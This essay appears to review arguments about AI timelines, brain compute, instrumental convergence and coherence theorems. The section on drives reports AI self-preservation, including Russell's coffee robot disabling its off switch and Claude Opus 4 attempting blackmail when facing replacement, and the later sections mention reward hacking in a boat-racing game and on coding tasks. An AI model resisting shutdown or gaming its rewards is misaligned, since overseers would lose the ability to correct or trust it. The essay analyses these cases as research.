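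The worm *C. elegans* is a good reason for caution. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but Larson told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the worm's behaviour. The lack of such a model shows that nobody had tested the signal-counting approach on a complete animal. It doesn't show that the worm needs a lot of computing, because the map leaves out how strong the connections are.

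One difficulty was that, according to Erik De Schutter, researchers had no reliable way to measure how a neuron turns a particular pattern of inputs into an output. Eve Marder said that researchers can't know which details of a circuit matter unless they know what the circuit is for, and that for most of the brain nobody does. Better instruments might not be enough. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter anything. They found interesting patterns, but these did not explain how the chip processed information.

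Carlsmith acknowledged that his experts were not a representative sample and probably leaned towards low numbers. In an informal poll at an earlier workshop on brain emulation, participants, who were also self-selected, estimated that emulating a brain would take between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s, at least 1,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. However, copying a particular brain in detail is harder than matching what brains can do, so both estimates may be right.

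### From a brain to a date

Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several biological comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a weight.

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as the brain's training. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first billion seconds, or roughly 30 years. The evolution anchor instead counts the computing done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past, on the grounds that this is what it took to produce a human brain. Almost all of those nervous systems belonged to tiny worms called nematodes, so Cotra ignored the other animals. The total came to about 10^41 operations. (A later retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives 10^45, which seems to be a slip.)

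Most of the weight went to anchors in between, which assume training a network about as large as the brain. The computing power this requires depends on how long the network must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Training takes relatively little computing power if the tasks last seconds, but enormously more if they are projects that last years.

Cotra then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how much companies would spend on it, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount of computing required. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The anchors behind these dates differed by a factor of 10^17, so the dates are less precise than they look.

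### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He argued that brains and machines use resources so differently that knowing how much a brain uses is almost no help in predicting when AI will arrive. Nobody, he said, would predict human-level AI for the year engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts, the power a brain uses. He argued that counting operations is no better, since an AI system would use its operations for a different kind of process.

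Cotra's defenders could make the weaker claim that the forecast gives a rough latest date for AI, because any better method would only bring it sooner. Yudkowsky considers this reply too. It fails if ignorance about how to build AI makes the first attempts need far more computing power than biology did, because AI could then arrive after that date.

His comparison with watts is a good argument against treating the brain's FLOP/s as a threshold at which AI appears. It is less effective against Cotra, who spread her probability across many anchors and added a separate estimate for training. But it does show the weak point of her forecast, inferring what engineers will need from what biology used.

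### What happened

Enough time has passed to check the forecast. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took fewer than 10^26, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training. A commenter replied to that post that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

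| What is counted | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 (2020) | 10^23 |
| A human brain over 30 years, at 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 |
| Training most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26 |
| Rough middle of Cotra's forecast, with 2020 methods | 10^35 |
| All the nervous systems in our evolutionary past | 10^41 |

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the middle of the forecast at 10^35 operations, about twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used. That is a billion times what most 2026 models used, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because algorithms have improved since 2020. If they became three times as efficient each year, as the research group Epoch AI estimated, they would be about 700 times as efficient after six years. A 2026 model trained with 10^26 operations would then be equivalent to one trained with 7 × 10^28 by 2020 methods, which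 is still less than a millionth of 10^35.

Cotra's central estimate of the computing power needed for transformative AI seems too high. The alternative, that today's models are still a very long way from transformative AI, seems less likely. Astral Codex Ten observed that models could already do most tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through tasks that take hours, and could nearly do tasks that take a day. They now often finish day-long software tasks. If developers needed only a small fraction of the forecast computing power to get this far, they may not need most of the rest.

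Cotra's largest identifiable mistake was about algorithms, not neuroscience. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, and said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 program was an easy task.

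Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but small differences in annual growth compound. Her assumptions, and those of a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, implied that all the improvements combined would make AI training about 3.6 times as effective each year. Epoch's data implied 10.7 times. Over six years, training becomes about 2,000 times as effective at the first rate and about 1.5 million times as effective at the second. When John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model in 2025, the model's date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

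Even Epoch's figure for algorithms may be too low, because outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing Anthropic used. If a model reached the same ability with less computing, better algorithms must account for more of the gain. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

Errors about the brain matter little by comparison. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 is too low by a factor of 100, the network and its training need about 100 times as much computing. That delays the date by 3.6 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, and by about 2 years at 10.7-fold growth. If the brain does a million times more computing than Carlsmith thought, as some neuroscientists suspected, the delay is 11 years at the slower rate. Astral Codex Ten also found that the forecast barely changes if every anchor is dropped except the one based on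 a human brain learning from tasks that take hours to days.

Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and that view has held up fairly well, but not for the reason he discussed most. He thought researchers would find a wholly new method before the existing one paid off. Astral Codex Ten judges that no such method has appeared and that progress within the existing one has been fairly smooth and measurable, as Cotra assumed. The existing method paid off faster than she expected, and by 2022 she had moved her median to 2040.

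### Does evolution prove that search can find intelligence?

The evolution anchor rests on an older argument. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it with no more computing than evolution used.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a serious problem with the evolution anchor in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Anyone who asks how often evolution produces intelligence must live on a planet where it did. We would see one success whether evolution succeeds on every suitable planet or on one in a billion, so we can't tell from our own existence which is true. If the rate is one in a billion, a search like Earth's would need a billion attempts on average, and the anchor would rise from 10^41 operations to 10^50.

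They found a partial way around the problem by looking at animals that are not our ancestors. Octopuses and crows evolved considerable intelligence separately from us, and we would exist whether or not they had. Their intelligence is therefore evidence that evolution finds some kinds of intelligence easily, at least once animals have nervous systems, but it doesn't show how hard the last step to human abilities was.

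The timing of our own evolution may also be evidence of how long intelligence usually takes to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about 5 billion years into the Sun's 10-billion-year life. He saw no reason why evolution and the burning of a star should take similar amounts of time. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet. But if it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, on the rare planets where it does evolve it will mostly appear late, as it did on ours.

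Carter explained the delay by "hard steps". *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines these as steps that are "against the odds within the allowed time". Suppose evolution needs two of them, each taking 100 billion years on average, and a planet has only 10 billion. The chance of completing both in time is about (10/100)² / 2, or 1 in 200. With n such steps, the chance of finishing by time t grows roughly as t^n, so planets that finish in time do so, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way through the available time. One step gives a half and two give two-thirds, which is why Carter first proposed only one or two. Later models suggest that Earth will become uninhabitable in 1 to 1.9 billion years, long before the Sun dies. That puts us 70 to 80% of the way through the available time, which is consistent with more steps.

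Popular candidates for the hard steps are the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of humans. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are spaced fairly evenly, as the model predicts. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (*Science Advances*, February 2025), Daniel Mills and colleagues propose instead that complex cells, animals and humans each had to wait for the environment to change, because the early Earth could not support them. On this view, we arrived late because the planet was slow to become habitable for us, and luck had little to do with it. A step can also look unique if other lineages took it and then died out.

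Mills and colleagues say they have proposed a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not falsified it. They also point out that astrophysicists, economists and futurists had promoted the model, a claim about the history of life, for four decades, and very few evolutionary biologists had responded. Their co-author Adam Frank, an astrophysicist, wrote in Big Think that the two geobiologists on the team had never heard of it.

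The dispute matters less for AI than for the search for aliens. AI developers don't have to create life, photosynthesis or complex cells, so those steps could be extremely improbable without making AI any harder. Only the steps that produced intelligence are relevant, and Mills and colleagues mention anthropological grounds for doubting that humans are as unique as the model assumes. If they are right, Shulman and Bostrom's correction to the evolution anchor is small. Either way, the anchor is no longer the best evidence that a search process can find useful intelligence, because gradient descent is such a process and has already produced systems that write software.

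### Taking the brain out

Cotra's forecast fails the removal test. Without the biological anchors, it still predicts how fast computing and algorithms will improve, but it gives no date because it has no estimate of how much computation transformative AI needs. A forecaster can replace the anchors with measurements of AI systems, such as the length of the tasks they complete. This is a different argument, and its step from those tasks to transformative AI is also doubtful, but it doesn't depend on knowing what a synapse computes.

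Most claims about the danger of AI would hold even if estimates of the brain's computing power were wrong. Of Carlsmith's six premises about power-seeking AI, only the first, on whether such systems will be possible and affordable, draws on the brain. If matching the brain turned out to take 10^21 FLOP/s, people would have longer to prepare, but a power-seeking system would be no safer. An error in the estimates matters more for people who were unworried because they thought AI was decades away.

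One kind of protection does depend on the amount of computing needed. Some proposed international agreements would monitor large computer clusters, on the assumption that nobody could train a dangerous model without one. backslashN worries that Kaplan's figure undermines these agreements, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. Whether they are depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities require, as the reply to that post says. Developers' training records can help determine that amount, but estimates of the brain's computing power cannot.

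## Neuroscience: where drives come from, and whether an AI would have them

Arguments about what an AI system would want also draw on neuroscience. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Facebook, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued that people who fear a robot takeover confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. They reasoned that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those that had one. AI systems, in their view, didn't need to evolve this instinct because they never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

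LeCun and Zador support this by comparing species. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. LeCun and Zador conclude that the urge to dominate correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence. Their examples show that an intelligent animal need not seek dominance. They don't show that it can lack a drive to survive, because elephants and orangutans of both sexes try hard to stay alive.

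Jeff Hawkins, an entrepreneur who studies the brain in order to build intelligent machines, reaches a similar conclusion from anatomy. He thinks intelligence comes from the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which learns a model of the world. Such a model has no more goals than a map does. Fear and greed come from what he calls the old brain, which he doesn't plan to copy. In the *Jeff Hawkins* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says the real danger is self-replication, and that nobody in the next hundred years will build a factory that makes complete new factories. But a computer program needs only another computer to copy itself, so his hundred-year estimate applies to robots, not software.

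### A robot that only wants to fetch coffee

LeCun's Facebook post about the essay started an argument with Stuart Russell. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) records the exchange. Russell replied that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to protect itself. Almost any goal gives it a reason to, he argued, because a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. This idea is usually called instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals have reason to adopt the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

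Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person who might switch it off, and a button that disables the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the person will switch the robot off before it fetches the coffee with probability p. The robot earns 1 − p points on average if it leaves the person alone and 1 point if it presses the button. Pressing is better whenever p is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot a fear of death.

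LeCun answered that nobody would be stupid enough to build a powerful machine this way, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. He said designers would add safeguards to the objective and correct it when problems appeared. If that failed, he argued, a second machine built only to stop the first would win, because specialised machines beat general ones. Zador added that attacking people would rarely be the robot's best plan, because they fight back.

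Extending Russell's example shows how much protection a safeguard provides. In each case below, the person may switch the robot off before it fetches the first coffee.

| What the robot can earn or lose | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1 point for one coffee | Presses the button if p is above zero |
| The same, minus 10 points for pressing the button | Never presses it |
| 1 point for each of 1,000 coffees, minus 10 for pressing | Presses it if p is above 1% |
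| The same, but it can also lock the person out at no cost | Locks the door if p is above zero |

The penalty works for a single cup but fails when the robot has more to lose. A larger penalty would fix that, but it wouldn't stop the robot from locking the door. Zador himself had suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

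LeCun also pointed out that the robot loses its reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. This is true, and a good reason to give machines short tasks. He further argued that intermediate goals must be much weaker than built-in ones, or orangutans would seek dominance too. This is less convincing, because orangutans live mostly alone, and one that acted purely on calculation would have little to gain from ruling its neighbours.

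The two men also drew opposite lessons from Facebook. LeCun cited the company's decision several years earlier to stop maximising clicks as an example of people correcting a bad objective. Russell saw an example of clever people giving a very powerful system the wrong objective. Both descriptions are accurate. Facebook could fix its mistake because its software did nothing to prevent the change, and Russell worries about systems that would prevent it. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who took part in the debate, suspected that some of the remaining disagreement was about acceptable risk. He thought LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of fixing such mistakes, while Russell would not be if humanity's survival were at stake.

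Alexander Turner, whose theorem about power and reward functions came up earlier, thought everyone had missed the main question. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, written as TurnTrout, he said they should have debated how probable it is that, given a system's likely objectives, seeking power is its best strategy or something it learns to do. Russell's robot is a counterexample to the claim that self-preservation has to be built in, but a single invented example can't show how often self-preservation would appear without being built in, or how strong it would be.

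### A learner and a teacher in one brain

Steven Byrnes, who trained as a physicist, accepts much of Hawkins's picture of the brain and draws the opposite conclusion from it. He sets out his model in *Two subsystems*, part of a series called *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* that he revised in January 2026. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) The model has four main steps:

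1. More than 90% of the brain by volume learns from scratch. This part includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Early in life its outputs are useless, perhaps just twitches, and experience gradually makes them useful.
2. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that evolution wrote into the genes. One rule produces goosebumps in the cold. Another responds to undernourishment by causing hunger and reducing fertility.
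3. Some of these rules send rewards to the learning part, and the rewards determine what it becomes good at. The same program can learn chess or Go depending on what earns points. In the same way, similar kinds of cortex learn to bury nuts in a squirrel and to seek status in a person.
4. The rule-following part has crude senses of its own. A mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. Genes can't connect this reflex to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and nobody could say in advance which of its neurons will come to stand for birds.

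Byrnes calls the two parts the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem. The third step matches Pope's point that evolution set the rewards and the brain does the learning.

The fourth step creates a puzzle about social feelings. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist you admire. You feel ashamed, which is unpleasant, so on this model the hypothalamus and brainstem must be sending a negative reward. But they contain nothing that represents "scientist" or "admire", so something has to connect a learned idea to an inborn reaction.

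Byrnes's answer is a set of circuits that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the learning part and learns to predict one particular inborn reaction. Connections that improve the prediction are kept, and the others weaken. Suppose a small child has an inborn flinch whenever somebody shouts. The assessor for that flinch learns that certain thoughts, such as the thought of having just broken something, tend to come before it. As the child's ideas become more abstract, so do the thoughts that predict the reaction. Eventually the idea of looking foolish in front of a colleague triggers it, and the adult learns to avoid such situations, even though no gene specifies a reaction to colleagues.

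Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed cases. Many biologists think it evolved as a signal of play, and researchers have found circuits for it in rats by tickling them. Byrnes suggests that the inborn trigger is a slight sign of danger in an otherwise safe situation, such as a baby being tickled. An assessor that learns to predict the reaction could gradually extend it to more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, including the jokes that adults laugh at.

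### The missing drives include the kind ones

On this model, Hawkins is right that a cortex alone would have no drives, but Byrnes objects that nobody plans to build one. Hawkins wants machines that do useful work, so somebody must give them an equivalent of the steering part, and their safety depends on what goes into it.

Byrnes divides the possible contents into three groups. The first contains whatever general intelligence requires, probably including curiosity and perhaps an inborn interest in human speech. The second contains the other human drives, such as sympathy, guilt, a sense of fairness, hunger and jealousy. The third contains anything a programmer might invent, such as a reward for increasing a bank balance.

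Byrnes expects developers to use the first and third groups. Invented rewards are easy to write, and they work well while the system is weak. The bank-balance system makes good investments until it can hack the bank. Sympathy would be more useful for safety, but nobody knows how the brain produces it, and developers can build a capable system without it. He supports that last point by describing high-functioning sociopaths he has known, who understood ethics and could carry out elaborate plans but didn't care about behaving well.

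Byrnes therefore shares LeCun and Zador's premise that machines won't inherit our drives. LeCun and Zador find this reassuring because the missing drives include the urge to dominate, but Byrnes is alarmed that compassion would be missing too.

### How much of this do neuroscientists accept?

Good evidence supports the role of the deep structures in motivation. According to *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint review from February 2026, stimulating particular groups of cells there can make rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous, or produce something like the experience of isolation. Case reports describe people who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated these regions. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase socialising afterwards. These findings count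 against a neat division between noble motives in the cortex and base ones beneath it.

The review is mainly about variety among cells. Atlases of the whole mouse brain published in 2023 found the most types of neuron in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Many researchers had expected to find the most in the cortex, where one specialist had estimated there might be 1,000 types, but the cortex and the other learning areas mostly repeat the same few. The review uses Byrnes's division to explain this, because a learning machine can grow by adding copies of a standard part, but every inborn rule needs parts of its own. Swallowing alone requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing.

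The atlases are strong evidence about where the variety in cell types is, but weaker evidence for the explanation. The review reports no new data and credits Byrnes with inspiring the idea, so it is not an independent check on him. Its example of swallowing also suggests a different explanation. These regions control bodily functions, and they would need many cell types for that even if the cortex were full of inborn knowledge.

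The claim that most of the brain learns from scratch is the most contested part of the model. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), published a month before his essay with LeCun, Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the way their biological parents do.

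Zador argues that genes couldn't specify each connection in a large brain. Identifying one of 10^11 neurons takes about 37 bits, so specifying the target of each of the brain's 10^14 connections would take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, roughly 600,000 times what the human genome can hold. He proposes that genes instead encode rules for wiring the brain, and that these rules give learning a head start.

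Much of this is compatible with Byrnes's view, since he can place the burrowing and the hunting in the part of the brain that doesn't learn from scratch. He and Zador differ over the cortex. Zador points out that monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces as soon as they see one, and that humans and other primates have a patch of cortex devoted to recognising faces. He infers that some of the cortex's circuitry for faces is innate. Byrnes holds that the brainstem directs a newborn's attention to faces and the cortex learns from what it then sees, which also fits the monkeys' preference.

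In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes expects support from many neuroscientists who model the brain as a network that learns, such as Randall O'Reilly. But he expects opposition from most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, who think evolution gave the mind specialised modules. Nobody has surveyed the field, so the balance of opinion is unclear.

Thought Assessors have the least direct support. Songbirds show that something similar is possible. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises, while its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to or further from the remembered song. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. Its brain can compute a reward from something it has learned and change the rule depending on the social setting, but this is still a long way from explaining shame.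 The Asterisk essay, which is sympathetic to Byrnes, says the details are far from validated and that testing them would probably take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

### The reptile that isn't there

Byrnes's model resembles an old theory that neuroscientists have rejected. In the 1960s and 1970s, Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan promoted the "triune brain" theory, in which a reptilian brain evolved first, then a layer for emotion, and finally the neocortex. But the earliest vertebrates, about half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three layers. The theory also groups parts of the brain that neither work nor develop together.

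Hawkins keeps the mistaken part of this theory when he divides the brain into old and new. Byrnes divides it by function into two parts, one of which learns, and says that both are ancient. Even fruit flies have one structure for learning about smells and another for inborn reactions to them. The forebrain region that contains most of the learning part makes up 87% of a human brain and 45% of a crocodile's, so a crocodile has a good deal of what the theory says reptiles lack. This answers the objection about evolutionary history, but it doesn't show that Byrnes has put the boundary between the two parts in the right place.

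| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Deep structures help to drive hunger, thirst and some social behaviour | Established, mostly in rodents |
| These structures contain the greatest variety of neuron types | Established in mice |
| The human brain is a reptile's brain with newer layers on top | Rejected |
| Over 90% of the brain learns from scratch | Contested |
| All human motives come ultimately from the hypothalamus and brainstem | Contested |
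| Thought Assessors connect learned ideas to inborn reactions | Largely untested |
| A copy of human social drives would keep a very capable AI safe | Untested |

Byrnes uses MuZero, a game-playing program, to support the claim about all human motives. If MuZero received a reward of zero whatever it did, he argues, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. This is a fair description of MuZero, but it supports the claim about people only if the human brain learns in much the same way.

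The last row matters because copying our social drives is one of Byrnes's hopes for making AI safe. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* makes a broader case for learning from the brain but doesn't discuss his model. It also says that many of the relevant abilities are poorly understood, including the brain's ability to balance competing rewards. Even a perfect copy of our social drives wouldn't guarantee safety, since people with ordinary social instincts sometimes abuse power.

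### Taking out evolution and anatomy

LeCun and Zador are right that machines have no evolved instincts, but this gives their conclusion little support, because Russell's robot has none either. Their conclusion depends on the claim that developers will give machines safe objectives and be able to correct them. That is a claim about engineering and companies' incentives, and human evolution has no bearing on it. Hawkins's argument depends on the same claim, since his machines will need goals from somewhere. So does the view Boudry summed up as AI wanting "nothing much", at least for systems that people set to work on long tasks.

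Byrnes's warning is easier to defend without the neuroscience. Programs that learn from rewards often find ways to earn them that their designers didn't intend. One AI system in a boat-racing game stopped racing and circled to collect power-ups, because this scored more points. Byrnes also doesn't need the example of sociopaths to show that at least narrow skills can exist without sympathy, since AlphaZero plays superb chess and cares about nobody. Without the model of the brain, however, he loses his main reason to expect that future AI will work this way, and anyone hoping to copy human kindness into an AI loses the plan for doing so.

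Zador supports Byrnes on the first of these. He argues in his paper that a machine able to do everything people do would have to follow the same design principles as a brain. This is awkward for Zador, who also co-wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator*. He could reply that engineers can copy the wiring for seeing and moving and leave out the drives. But if Byrnes is right that a brain-like learner needs rewards, engineers would have to write new rewards, and Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to do that safely.

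### Language models learned from people who have drives

Today's language models don't fit either side's picture well, because no part of their training resembles a hypothalamus and nobody writes a rule about bank balances. The models first learn to predict text, most of it written by humans. Developers then usually train a second network to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its scores as rewards.

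LeCun and Zador's essay does not consider that a machine could acquire something like a survival instinct by imitating creatures that have one. In February 2023 a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which called itself Sydney, told a *New York Times* journalist that it wanted to break its rules and that he should leave his wife. The Transmitter suggests that hostile exchanges on the internet may have contributed to this behaviour. Although Sydney had no evolutionary history, it was trained on text written by people who did. The historian Yuval Noah Harari went further at Davos in January 2026, saying that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quotes him sceptically and asks whether a machine can want anything. That question matters less for safety than it seems to, because a model that only acts the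 part of a machine resisting shutdown could still do damage if it controlled real tools.

Byrnes says that his argument doesn't transfer directly to language models. He thinks they follow instructions sensibly because most of their ability comes from imitating people, and that this advantage will disappear in brain-like systems that work things out for themselves. He also thinks language models will never become AGI. Many AI researchers disagree, and if they are right, his model of the brain has little bearing on AI safety, as the Asterisk essay acknowledges. His concern about rewards would still partly apply, because developers also train language models by reinforcement. The models that cheated on coding tasks are an example.

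Russell's argument applies to any system that plans towards a goal, however it is built. Byrnes usefully narrows it by arguing that the pressure towards self-preservation comes from caring about the future state of the world, especially weeks or months ahead, because staying in operation only has time to make a difference over periods that long. In 2019 LeCun could reply that essentially no AI system was autonomous, but that reply is out of date now that companies run language models as agents on tasks that last a day.

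Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in tests where a fictional company was about to replace it. It might have been planning, or imitating the many stories in which a threatened machine fights back. LeCun's remark about the coffee suggests a way to tell which. A system that protects itself only to complete a task should stop resisting once the task is finished, or once it learns that its replacement will finish the job equally well. A system that picked up the habit from human writing might keep resisting in both cases.

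## Economics: must a capable AI maximise expected utility?

Russell's coffee robot compares its options by a single number, its average score. Many people who worry about AI risk expect any very capable system to do much the same, however its developers build it. Their reason comes from economics and from decision theory, the study of how to choose well. The argument runs:

1. Unless an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility, someone can lead it into a sure loss. (Writers on AI call a result of this kind a coherence theorem.)
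2. A very capable AI system will not leave itself open to sure losses.
3. So it will act as if it maximises expected utility.
4. An agent like that pursues a fixed goal without limit, so it will seek power and resist shutdown.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in papers from 2007 and 2008. He set out to derive expected utility from the need to avoid "vulnerabilities", meaning ways of losing resources for nothing. Yudkowsky developed the argument in several essays, including *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He compares the theorems to spotlights that all shine on one mathematical structure, and thinks no rival to expected utility has anywhere near as much support.

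### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

A bet on a fair coin that pays £10 for heads and costs £4 for tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. Expected utility works the same way, but with a number for how much the agent wants each outcome in place of the money:

expected utility = sum over all outcomes of (probability × utility)

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known account of when an agent's choices fit this formula. In the usual modern version of their theorem, an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. In the axioms, X, Y and Z are lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

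| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any X and Y, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. |
| Transitivity | If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. |
| Continuity | If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse. |
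| Independence | If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z). |

The agent doesn't have to calculate anything, because an observer can work out the utilities from its choices. Suppose it prefers a car to a bicycle and a bicycle to nothing. Let the car have a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a bicycle and a 30% chance of the car, the bicycle's utility is 0.3. It should then prefer a 20% chance of the car, with an expected utility of 0.2, to a 50% chance of the bicycle, with an expected utility of 0.15.

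The theorem is sound, but it assumes the axioms. It gives no reason why a person or a machine must satisfy them, and it isn't about losses or exploitation.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley went through the other results that writers on AI had cited and found none that supports the first step of the argument. Savage's theorem and the Bolker-Jeffrey theorem also start from axioms about preferences. Cox's theorem is about degrees of belief. "Dutch book" arguments show that a bookmaker can guarantee a loss for someone whose beliefs break the laws of probability, but they put no limits on what that person wants. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that an agent who doesn't maximise expected utility has another policy available that is never worse and sometimes better. But it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete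 and transitive.

### Paying three times for the same job

Philosophers defend the axioms with money pumps. A money pump is a series of offers that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew all the offers in advance.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The academic would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much higher. But they prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the full professorship to the associate one, because each time the extra prestige is worth the $500 cut in salary. The dean charges $20 each time to change the offer from full to assistant professor, then to associate, then back to full. The academic now has the original offer and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

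An academic who looked ahead could escape by stopping at the assistant professorship. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, therefore put the payment first. In terms of the story, the dean asks for $20 to leave the full professorship alone. If the academic refuses, the dean offers the associate post, and if they refuse that too, the assistant post. Someone who refuses everything stays a full professor and pays nothing. But the academic reasons backwards:

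- Offered the assistant post at the end, they would take it, because they prefer it to the full professorship.
- Refusing the associate post would therefore make them an assistant professor, so they would take the associate post.
- Refusing to pay would therefore make them an associate professor. They prefer a full professorship minus $20, so they pay.

This is a good argument against circular preferences, but an agent can avoid them and still not maximise expected utility. Gustafsson's arguments for the four axioms also depend on one another. His argument for transitivity assumes completeness, the one for independence assumes both, and the one for continuity assumes all three, so if completeness fails, the other three arguments fail too.

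### An egg or a wedding album

Completeness is a substantive assumption, even though an agent with two options has to do something, because it rules out what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Thornley distinguishes this from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 would prefer either pot if it held an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg might not give them one.

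An agent with gaps in its preferences seems open to exploitation. Let A be the egg, A- the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-, but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A and might trade A for B, then B for A-. Neither trade goes against its preferences, but together they leave it a dollar worse off.

An agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If it has given up A for B, it will refuse A-, because A- is worse than A. It keeps B, the album, and loses nothing it cares about by refusing, because it never preferred A- to B.

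Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent gives up A for a choice between B and a third item, C, and that B is worse than A, so the rule requires C. This would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and the agent would have foreseen this and kept A.

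Gustafsson agrees that trading the egg for the album and back doesn't reliably exploit anyone, because the victim may keep the album. So he constructs a series of offers that a cautious agent can't escape. Cautious here means the agent won't pass up an option if doing so might leave it with something worse and can't leave it with anything better. The agent starts with the egg, and accepting any offer ends the series.

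| Offer | What the cautious agent does, and why |
|---|---|
| 1. The egg minus $1 | Accepts. Refusing might leave it with the egg minus $2, and can't lead to anything it prefers. |
| 2. The egg minus $2 | Might accept or refuse. Refusing leads to the album, and it has no preference between the two. |
| 3. The album | Accepts. Refusing might leave it with the album minus $1, and can't lead to anything it prefers. |
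| 4. The album minus $1 | Might accept, or might keep the egg. |

The agent works this out from the bottom row up and pays a dollar at once, although it could have refused every offer and kept the egg.

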